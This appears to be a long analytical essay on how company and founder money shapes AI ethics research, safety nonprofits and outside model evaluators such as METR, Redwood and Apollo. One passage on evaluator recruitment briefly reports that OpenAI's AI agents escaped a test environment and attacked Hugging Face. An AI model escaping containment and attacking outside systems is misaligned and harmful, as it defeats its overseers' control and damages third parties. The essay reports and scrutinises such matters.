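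Ochigame's main evidence is a dispute over a California bill. The bill would have ended cash bail and expanded the use of software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In late 2018 the Partnership's staff drafted advice to the state's Judicial Council and asked academic members to contribute. Ochigame and three colleagues objected that no adjustment could make such software fair, since it relies on records of arrests and convictions, which depend partly on whom the police choose to stop. The draft listed minimum requirements for using the software responsibly. Joichi Ito, the lab's director, complained to a hedge fund billionaire that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but he kept the lab in it. (Ito resigned in 2019 over money he had accepted from Jeffrey Epstein.)

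Ochigame's account is good evidence about one argument, because Ochigame was there and quotes the emails, but it is weaker evidence that commercial interest decided the outcome. As Ochigame points out, none of the large companies in the Partnership sold pretrial software, so they had little to lose whatever the advice was. Engineers' habit of seeing problems as things engineering can solve may explain the draft better. Ochigame also claims that most well-funded research on "ethical AI" fits the industry's agenda, but gives no count. The critics have ties too, which the article mentions. Ochigame had volunteered for a group that campaigns against prisons, and Omidyar financed both The Intercept and the research fund.

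### Ethics washing and the case for ethics staff

Ethics washing is using ethical language or ethics bodies to gain approval or avoid binding rules without changing conduct. A company can benefit from a set of principles and still follow them, so an accuser has to show that the company's conduct did not change.

Google announced an external advisory council in March 2019, after employees had protested against its military work. It cancelled the council little more than a week later, too soon to test whether it worked. Staff and outsiders had objected to one member, Kay Coles James of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people. Google said the council could not work as intended in that environment. The cancellation shows that a company may respond to pressure over ethics, but a council does little to constrain a company that can abolish it so easily.

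Facebook promised $7.5 million over five years for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), which Quiñonero Candela announced in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* (2019). Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, confirmed the support to the university in person at a Munich conference, according to TUM (2019). In Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019), the institute's director, Christoph Lütge, said he had a written assurance that it could spend the money on any research it liked. No Facebook employee would sit on its advisory board. The grant would also pay for temporary researchers instead of permanent professorships, which Lütge thought would reduce the pressure to please Facebook in the hope of more money.

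That last argument could also support the opposite conclusion, because an institute whose staff are on short contracts soon needs another grant. The written assurance was also hard for outsiders to check. In a reply published by the Bavarian state parliament, the state government said that its science ministry did not have the exact text of the contract. It passed on the university's statement that Facebook had set no conditions and could have no influence. Lütge also made a broader defence that did not depend on Facebook's motives. He told Times Higher Education that a company may improve its reputation by funding research if the research makes algorithms fairer or safer, and that Facebook could not simply hand over the money and ignore the findings.

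The best defence against the charge of ethics washing is that ethics staff inside companies have changed some products. In 2021 Twitter's ethics team tested the software that automatically cropped photographs, found that it somewhat favoured white faces over black ones and women over men, and published the results. Twitter largely stopped using it. In 2022 Microsoft withdrew features that claimed to read people's emotions from their faces, after a review under its own responsible AI standard. Both companies gave up a feature rather than just adjusting it, which one would not expect from Ochigame's account. However, neither feature was central to its company's profits, and Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk, disbanded the ethics team in November 2022.

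Interviews with people in such jobs suggest that these limits are common. Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020) reports on research by Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf, who spoke to "ethics owners" at many Silicon Valley companies. These employees often had to present ethics in market terms, and tended to adopt practices that did not affect profits. Colleagues expected technical solutions, although many of the worst social effects come from products that work as intended. Moss and Metcalf still thought that ethics owners could do useful work, especially by sharing detailed accounts of what had succeeded or failed. Metcalf, a co-founder of an ethics consulting firm, had an interest in that conclusion.

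### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

The best-known dispute over company ethics research began in December 2020, when Google parted ways with Timnit Gebru, the co-lead of its Ethical AI team. Vardi recounts in *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior* that managers had asked Gebru to withdraw an unpublished paper on the risks and biases of large language models, or to remove the names of all the Google co-authors. Many of her colleagues called this censorship.

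Gebru said Google fired her. By her account, she had asked who objected to the paper and why, and offered to agree on a leaving date if the company would not meet her conditions. Google instead ended her employment immediately, citing an email in which she had criticised its treatment of women and minorities. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff that the company had accepted her resignation. He said the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, when the rules required two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

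Both sides agree that Google was developing large language models and that its managers decided whether a paper about the dangers of these models could carry its employees' names. For the question of conflicts of interest, those facts matter more than whether Gebru resigned. Dean's criticisms of the paper may have been fair, but outside reviewers, who have no stake in the product, ordinarily judge whether a paper has overlooked relevant work. The reviewers accepted this paper, which appeared in March 2021 at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a leading venue for research on AI ethics.

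*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) cites leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff before publishing on certain topics. Those documents make it harder to see Gebru's case as an ordinary dispute about deadlines. In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead, saying that she had broken its security rules by moving confidential files. FAccT then suspended Google's sponsorship for that year.

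### How a company can shape evidence without fraud

Disputes like Gebru's are rare and conspicuous. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes less visible ways a company can shape what scientists learn about its products, even if everyone involved is honest. Most of the paper's examples come from social media.

A company can leave its own research unpublished. Its staff are often the first to notice harm because they have the data on what users do, but confidentiality agreements prevent them from discussing it. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children who used its apps and virtual reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues treat Gebru's case as another example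 of suppression, though they wrongly say her paper was already published when Google objected to it. They suspect that companies have suppressed much more research than has leaked, which is plausible but impossible to check from outside.

Publishing only favorable results has a similar effect. Facebook employees published a study that found hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. Hate speech was already at a peak when Facebook acted, and it declined on other platforms too, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no Facebook paper on a failed measure. They infer that the company had probably tried other measures, since hate speech had been a problem for it from the start.

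The design of a study also affects what it finds. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. Meta's researchers used a 10 per cent threshold in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. In Meta's joint project with academics on the 2020 US election, people who stopped using Facebook were less likely to vote for Donald Trump, and chance alone would produce a result at least that strong 1.5 per cent of the time. Because the researchers were testing many outcomes, they applied a standard correction that raised this figure to 7.6 per cent, and they treated the result as not significant. The correction was reasonable, but the result would have passed the 10 per cent threshold Meta had used for benefits.

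While the election project was running, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content. The researchers did not disclose these measures when they first published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the measures to filters fitted to a factory's chimneys only while someone is measuring the pollution.

Companies also decide who gets their data. The academics who led the election project already had ties to Meta, and Meta had to approve every experiment. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". Companies can also provide incomplete data without intending to mislead. Researchers in an earlier Facebook programme waited almost two years for data, then discovered that it omitted nearly half of the users whose politics Facebook could identify. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no indication that the omission was deliberate.

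### Industrial selection in numbers

Company funding can subtly shift a field's findings without anyone altering results. This shift, called industrial selection, occurs when companies fund researchers for the views or methods they already have. Those researchers may be entirely independent in their daily work, because their sponsor has no need to interfere.

In an invented example, 100 researchers are studying whether a product harms its users. Fifty run short experiments, and 20 per cent of their papers report harm. The other fifty follow users for years, and 60 per cent of their papers report harm. If each researcher publishes two papers a year, the field produces 200 papers a year, of which 80, or 40 per cent, report harm.

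Now suppose the company funds the fifty experimenters, who hire assistants and double their output to 200 papers a year. The others still write 100, so half of the researchers produce two thirds of the literature. Papers that report harm rise to 100, but their share falls from 40 to 33 per cent. Anyone who summarises the field by that share will conclude that the evidence of harm has weakened, although no researcher has changed a method or an opinion.

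The effect can grow over time. If universities hire the next 100 researchers in proportion to published papers, about 67 of the jobs go to experimenters. With the same funding, that group then writes 80 per cent of the papers, and the share of all papers reporting harm drops to 28 per cent. Some experimenters will also become editors and reviewers, and may sincerely prefer the methods they know best.

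Something similar happened in cardiology. Drug companies funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and those scientists became prominent in the field. A large trial later found that some of the drugs increased deaths among patients.

The calculation depends on assumptions that may not hold in AI ethics. A public funder could restore the balance by giving the other fifty researchers the same support. The company might not know or care which approach its grantees prefer. The calculation also doesn't show which group is right. If the long studies exaggerate harm, the company's money will have made the field more accurate, though that isn't a safe assumption.

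### How many AI researchers have company ties

Abdalla and Abdalla tried to measure how far company money had spread in universities by checking whether 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies. They counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020. The groups in the table overlap.

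| Professors | Company funding | No company funding | Unknown | Funded share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| With an AI ethics paper | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

Abdalla and Abdalla concluded that most AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", but their data do not support so strong a claim. They counted a grant from early in a career the same as a current one, and they could not establish the funding of 16 of the 49 ethics researchers. The share who had taken company money could therefore be as low as 39 per cent, if none of the 16 had, or as high as 71 per cent, if all of them had. The share they found was the same for AI professors generally, so the figures are not evidence that companies singled out ethics researchers.

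Counting graduate fellowships, internships and past jobs as ties raised the proportion of ethics researchers with a tie to 32 of the 33 known cases. That mostly shows that computer scientists commonly spend time at a large company. The count also excludes the philosophers, lawyers and sociologists who do much of the work in AI ethics. It covers only four elite universities, in the period before generative AI brought far more money into the industry.

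The paper's title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla admit that they chose the tobacco comparison partly to provoke a gut reaction, because colleagues who read early drafts had insisted that peer review was enough protection. They also acknowledge that lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' intentions, whereas nobody has comparable documents about technology companies, so they do not claim that these companies' influence is intentional. Google itself argued in 2017 that work by a watchdog, the Campaign for Accountability, was questionable because Google's rival Oracle had funded the group.

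More recent figures cover AI research as a whole. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) checked the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences for funding sources. The share with industry funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, the median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or nonprofit funding and 10 for those without declared funding.

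Industry-funded papers are clearly better known, but funding explains little of why some papers get more citations than others. The correlation between industry funding and citations was 0.133. Gnewuch and Ruas take this to mean that funding accounts for 13.3 per cent of the variation in citations, but the correct share is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2 per cent. They also describe industry-funded research as insular because it cites other industry-funded work more than average, but by their own measure, papers in the other two groups had an even stronger tendency to cite work from their own group.

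### The 2026 study of social media research

The most thorough investigation of company ties concerns a neighbouring field, social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors, published in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and some of their sister journals. For each author, the researchers looked for funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, employment there, or collaboration with the companies' staff. They counted a tie as disclosable if it fell within the period covered by the journal's policy, which was three to five years.

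By that standard, 49 per cent of the papers had at least one author with a disclosable tie. Only 20 per cent showed any link to industry in the published text, even counting the authors' affiliations and acknowledgements. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a disclosable tie.

About 21 per cent of the individual authors had a disclosable tie, most often to Meta. The researchers added up the years in which each author had received funding from each company or worked with its staff, and found that a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of the total. Authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had ties.

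Some editors and reviewers also had industry ties. The researchers identified 80 academics who edited 167 of the papers, and 34 per cent of these editors had a disclosable tie to one of the companies. The published papers mentioned none of those ties. Of the papers handled by editors with industry ties, 11 per cent were by the editor's current or recent co-authors, while the researchers found no such case among the independent editors. About 30 per cent of the 82 reviewers who agreed to be named also had ties.

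Combining these results, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated that four in five of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a company tie. This is the least secure of their figures because they assumed that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who gave their names. They also counted a paper as tied if just one of perhaps a dozen people had a link to any of the four companies, even a company whose platform the paper did not discuss.

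Other features of the method probably made the figures too low. The researchers compared public records with the editors' CVs and found that the records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which an editor had received company funding. Public data also omit shareholdings, consulting fees and unrestricted gifts.

Papers with industry ties received about twice as much attention as the rest, whether the researchers measured academic citations, news coverage, social media posts or mentions in policy documents. The researchers also sorted the papers into five groups according to the earlier work they cited. Industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, much of which tests users' reactions to false headlines. They were sparse in research on platform dynamics, the group most likely to reveal harm from platform design. In the other three groups, on mental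 health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks, ties were about as common as in the whole sample.

One would expect that pattern if companies preferred research that puts responsibility on users, but it does not prove that they do. The researchers examined broad topics and did not test whether papers with company ties reached conclusions more favourable to the companies. Outsiders cannot readily check individual cases because the researchers withheld their data to avoid identifying anyone. The researchers disclosed their own ties, including funding and computing credits from Microsoft for a centre to which two of them belong, though these would give them a reason to play the problem down rather than exaggerate it.

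These percentages come from social media research and cannot simply be applied to AI ethics, but the underlying problem carries over. Google, Meta and Microsoft are major AI developers, and only a chatbot's developers can see how all its users behave. The journals in the study also publish prominent AI papers, so the same casual attitude to disclosure may well affect those.

But AI ethics researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which have different rules and habits. They can also question a chatbot from outside or download a model its developer has released, whereas researchers studying a social network's feed often need the company's permission to see anything useful. Charitable foundations also fund AI ethics research, and technology founders finance some of those foundations. To find out how common undisclosed ties are in AI ethics, someone would have to trace the ties of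 the field's authors, editors and reviewers in the same way.

### Whether the money causes the difference

These counts show associations, which could have innocent explanations. Companies may seek out researchers who are already prominent, in which case fame leads to the ties. A paper that uses a platform's private data may attract attention because the data are good. Network scientists who study platform dynamics may not need company money, or may never apply for it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether ties change researchers' priorities or companies choose people whose priorities already suit them.

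A researcher could test this by comparing what academics worked on before and after their first company grant. If their topics and conclusions stayed the same but their output rose, that would point to industrial selection, while a change of direction would suggest that the money influenced them. A better test would compare people who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly lost, since the two groups should be about equally prominent at the start. Companies would have to release their lists of applicants for this.

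Evidence from medicine gives some reason to expect company funding to influence AI ethics research. Studies funded by drug and device manufacturers routinely report better results for products than other studies do, and scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. But the sponsor of a drug trial plainly wants a particular outcome, while it is often unclear what result a company would want from a paper on the meaning of fairness. The company may care only that researchers keep discussing fairness instead of a ban on the technology.

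Company money also does not reliably buy agreement. A Microsoft researcher co-founded the AI Now Institute in New York, and Microsoft and Google provided some of its early funding, yet in 2019 the institute called for a ban on using emotion recognition in important decisions about people. Gebru did some of her most critical work while employed by Google. These examples count against the idea that funders control individuals, but industrial selection is a claim about averages, and a field can lean one way even if many of its researchers dissent.

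Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 specialists in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them for *Studying People to Study AI*. One interviewee, a nonprofit manager, said much of the evidence comes from companies with a business incentive to make their models look robust. Others valued the companies' data and skilled staff, and one wanted company research to be more academic.

The interviews also suggest that money can narrow what a field studies even when the funder has no view about the results. One researcher designed a study of how people interact with AI, using neuroscience methods at an estimated cost of $300,000, but lost a major grant and could not carry it out. Another put the cost of a purely computational paper at less than $1,000. If funders do not pay for the expensive studies, academics will mostly produce the cheap ones, and research on how AI affects people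 will depend more heavily on the companies that can afford it.

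## Founders' money in AI safety organisations and evaluators

Much of the charitable money that AI safety researchers and campaigners can take instead of company grants comes from people who founded or invested in technology companies. Some of these donors have backed the AI developers that their grantees study. The same donors support several third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test models or rate a company's safety practices. An evaluator that takes no money from a company can therefore still depend on someone who profits when that company does well.

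### How technology fortunes reached the field

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. That summer the institute divided about $7 million among 37 research teams, using Musk's money and a smaller grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and he co-founded OpenAI in December 2015. The institute's largest gift came in 2021 and had no connection to AI companies. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, donated tokens that the institute valued at about $665 million. When the institute published its pause letter in 2023, Musk's first gift was a small part of what it had received.

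Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, became the field's dominant funder. It has directed about $7 billion to all causes since 2014, nearly all from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. It is on course to give $2 billion in 2026, about half to global health charities.

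Its share of AI safety funding is harder to establish. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, puts its AI safety grants at about $336 million since 2017, or 30 to 40 per cent of all tracked funding. The article's totals are a rough guide at best. It later gives the same $336 million as the total for all causes since 2011, which cannot be right, and describes $37.8 billion as roughly seven times that sum, when it is more than a hundred times.

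Single grants are easier to check, and they can be very large relative to the recipient's budget. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to tax filings that the newsletter quotes. The drop does not necessarily mean that Redwood lost donors, because charities often record a grant covering several years in the first of them. In November 2025 it received a grant that Coefficient Giving's records list at $36,566,000, more than twelve times the $2.9 million it spent in 2024.

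Applicants whom Coefficient Giving rejects may have few other funders to approach. After it declined a $1 million request from the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety project, the founder described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". A rejected applicant may be biased, but Coefficient Giving has itself published an appeal for more funders to enter the field.

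The table shows where the main funders get their money. The sums for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy come from *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, so the same caution applies to them.

| Funder | Source of its money | Sums | Recipients include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune | About $7 billion since 2014, all causes | Redwood Research, Center for AI Safety |
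| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a backer | $150 million since 2019 | METR, on the fund's recommendation |
| Longview Philanthropy | Pooled donations | $198 million for reducing AI risk | METR |
| OpenAI Foundation | A 26 per cent stake in OpenAI | At least $1 billion planned for 2026 | More than 200 community nonprofits |
| Anthropic, as a company | Its own budget | $200 million with the Gates Foundation, $150 million for fellowships | Nonprofits that will host 1,000 fellows |

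### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

The OpenAI Foundation depends more directly on one AI company than any other large funder does. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation, its nonprofit parent, held 26 per cent of the business. That stake made up most of the foundation's assets of roughly $130 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that the foundation also shared all but one of its board members with the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, presented the foundation's ties to the company as an advantage, because the nonprofit will have more to give if the company succeeds.

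US law requires most large foundations to pay out 5 per cent of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation would have to pay out $6.5 billion under this rule, but it is exempt because it is legally a public charity. It plans to spend $1 billion in 2026, which is less than 1 per cent of its assets, although it could not give much more without selling shares. It has pledged $25 billion for work on health and "AI resilience", but in January OpenAI would not say when the foundation would pay the money out.

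The OpenAI Foundation announced its first big round of grants in December 2025, giving $40.5 million to more than 200 nonprofits for work such as AI literacy and job training. OpenAI also started a $2 million programme for research on the harms of AI. Some critics called this "grantwashing", arguing that it could draw researchers into a conflict of interest while leaving the largest risks unexamined.

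One recipient's experience suggests that accepting a grant need not stop an organisation from criticising its funder. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, accepted a $450,000 grant while belonging to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that questions the foundation's independence. PICO's director told the Chronicle that the money came with no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to any charity, and that PICO would stay in the coalition. This is a single case, and the director spoke soon after the grant, before any decision about renewing it.

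During its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed other members of the coalition, asking several nonprofits for internal messages about their funding and information about any links to him. It was fair to ask whether a competitor was paying for the campaign, and critics ask much the same question about OpenAI's grants. But the nonprofits saw the subpoenas as intimidation by a company with far greater resources.

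### Funders who invested in the companies

In May 2021 Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Anthropic's announcement also named Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, among the investors. Coefficient Giving spends Moskovitz's money, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which helps fund the evaluator METR.

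A funder who owns shares in AI companies and pays for honest scrutiny of them has a conflict of interest, because damaging findings may lose the funder money. The evaluator has a different secondary interest, which is its next grant. The funder's shares could influence what the evaluator reports only if its staff believed that a harsh verdict might lose them that grant, or if the funder had chosen them because they were unlikely to reach one. Anyone alleging that the evaluator is biased therefore has to show what the funder rewards, in addition to showing that it owns shares.

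Investors may also have sold their shares or given them to charity. Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the 2026 study of social media research, expected defenders of the evaluators to say this. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects to the structure of the field, whatever individual donors have done with their shares. A donor who gives shares to a charity can no longer profit from them, but the charity's grant budget depends on their price for as long as it keeps them.

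After Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested METR as an evaluator in September 2026, Bass (2026) made a far stronger accusation in a post on X. Bass claimed that Moskovitz had placed Anthropic shares in the Good Ventures Foundation, that their value had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and that METR could not put that growth at risk. Bass concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll".

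METR's published list of funders contradicts part of this. It includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, and METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and that METR has since sought other donors. Indirect links remain through Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the list is incomplete, since it ends with thanks to "many others". These are reasons to ask METR about its donors' investments, but they do not show that METR works for any donor.

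An AI company can also own shares in an evaluator. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of AI models. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of the assessors it would admit to its operations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the evaluators' shared independence standard bars financial control by the company under assessment, but not expressly by its competitors. If Anthropic still owns the stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it. The worry would be that Goodfire might judge OpenAI too harshly, though the public announcements do not indicate that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

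### Family and career ties

The best-known family tie connects Coefficient Giving with Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving when it was called Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The couple have not hidden their relationship. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced any grant, but also no mechanism that would prevent such influence.

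Alexander Berger has led Coefficient Giving since 2023, so Karnofsky was not running it when he joined Anthropic. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger told the news site Semafor in 2026. Outsiders could more easily accept that if they knew who decides on grants to Anthropic's evaluators and whether anyone with a personal tie withdraws from the decision.

Career ties are more common and harder to interpret. Page Hedley, the chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman cites this as an example of a revolving door between companies, funders and supposedly independent evaluators. But a former employee can be biased for or against the company. In 2025 Hedley helped to organise an open letter asking state attorneys general to block OpenAI's restructuring, which someone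 hoping to return to the company would be unlikely to do.

Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to the safety document for its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a report by the evaluator Transluce assessing how GPT-4o and other models respond to people with mental health problems. People who assess a product they once helped examine may be reluctant to find that the earlier work missed something, but they may also know best where to look for problems.

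Evaluators recruit from one another too. OpenAI called in METR and Redwood after its AI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the two organisations had published a 91-page analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI's premises with two METR researchers, and METR's website now lists him among its technical staff. Moves like this are normal in a small field, but they mean a second opinion may come from the first evaluator's former or future colleagues.

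### Gifts that depend on a share price

AI companies' employees may soon be among the largest donors. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together had about $370 billion available for charity. Giving away a tenth of that each year would mean $37 billion in annual donations. Berger told Semafor to expect roughly $40 billion a year, which he said was less than a tenth of American philanthropy.

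These projections cover all causes and depend on share prices and on promises that people may not keep. If share prices halved, the $37 billion would fall to $18.5 billion. But if AI safety received just 1 per cent of the $37 billion, that $370 million a year would exceed the total that *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports Coefficient Giving has spent on the subject since 2017. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 brought that prospect closer, because employees can sell or give away listed shares far more easily than unlisted ones.

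The Next Web warns that scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations, so budgets for scrutiny could collapse just when it is most needed. If evaluators accept gifts from founders, their budgets do depend on those valuations. It is less certain that a collapse would come when scrutiny is most needed, since a crash in AI shares would probably also slow the spending that makes new models possible.

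When employees of an AI company fund an evaluator that assesses it, their freedom to stop giving is a much greater threat to the evaluator's independence than any effect its reports might have on the company's share price. Suppose, using invented figures, that an evaluator has an annual budget of $10 million, of which $4 million comes from these employees. If a critical report lowers the company's share price by 5 per cent and the employees reduce their gifts in proportion, the evaluator loses $200,000, or 2 per cent of its budget. If the employees take offence and stop giving, it loses 40 per cent.

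METR has changed its position on donations from employees of AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to them as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now states that it cannot accept donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction. An employee's money may still reach METR through a pooled fund if the employee did not direct it there.

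### METR as a check on Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on course to lose control of advanced AI agents. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and asked people not to call them audits. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to do so.

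METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED; the Pew Charitable Trusts; the Packard Foundation; and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK government's AI Security Institute has also contributed, and the European Union's AI Office pays METR for technical assistance. The charity database GiveRadar puts METR's annual revenue at $14 million (*Model Evaluation and Threat Research*). METR has a wider range of funders than Redwood, and several of them have no evident interest in how Anthropic fares.

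OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers charge for model use. METR describes the free tokens as "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so they subsidise its work generally, beyond what it needs to test a particular company's product. METR discloses the arrangement but not its monetary value, so an outsider cannot tell how much it would cost to replace.

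METR's staff also have ties to the companies. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI and other companies. Shortly before Anthropic's share offering, another evaluator was assessing the company while discussing a job there. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees. METR has also worked from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

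The AI Evaluator Forum's shared standard for evaluators did not require METR to report the job talks in its checklist. The relevant question is whether staff "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor, so METR could truthfully answer no. The question also does not cover Cunningham's recent employment. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which requires authors to declare relevant interests from the previous four years.

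But METR disclosed the job talks in its own assessment, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. Its conflict-of-interest policy sets a more demanding test than the checklist. Staff must write down any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many outsiders would trust an assessor less if they knew the assessor hoped to join the company. Disclosure lets readers take this into account, but recusal, meaning withdrawal from the assessment, would have made that unnecessary.

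Gyges objects to the whole arrangement, arguing that METR would fail the legal standard of independence for accountants, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The lack of authority is the most serious problem, and more money from better donors would not solve it. Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it liked, whereas a bank cannot dismiss a government supervisor who asks awkward questions.

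Under the terms of access, Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), published on the French site Clubic. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also provides the six evaluators with equipment and a place to work. Its own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators who use Anthropic's equipment in its offices meet the operational condition only loosely.

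On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed that finding weeks before selling shares to the public. The finding is some evidence that METR does not simply endorse what it is told, though it reached the same overall verdict on risk as the company.

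Readers cannot fully check either conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Commercial secrecy is a believable reason for the redactions, but they leave the public relying on METR's judgement, which makes METR's independence more important.

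### Evaluators that charge the companies

Other evaluators take payment from the companies they assess. Apollo Research generally asks for the market price of its work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars fees that depend on the outcome and separate grants or investments from companies Apollo evaluates, and requires anyone with a financial interest in a company to stay out of that evaluation. Epoch AI tracks trends in the field, and its *Our funding* lists paid model evaluations for Musk's company xAI in 2025 and a small project for Anthropic in 2024.

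A fee is visible and ends with the contract, while free access can continue for years without appearing in any accounts. But a paid evaluator wants to be hired again, so it also has a reason to avoid offending the client. Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty when it hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. It said that money from a pool of companies or from government would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

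Rivals who hope to win METR's work also have an interest in this argument, because they gain from doubts about METR, however well founded those doubts are. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) reported for Axios that industry sceptics consider METR's ties to Anthropic disqualifying in the eyes of its competitors. Some well-connected people in Washington told Axios they were thinking of starting evaluation businesses.

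### SaferAI's ratings

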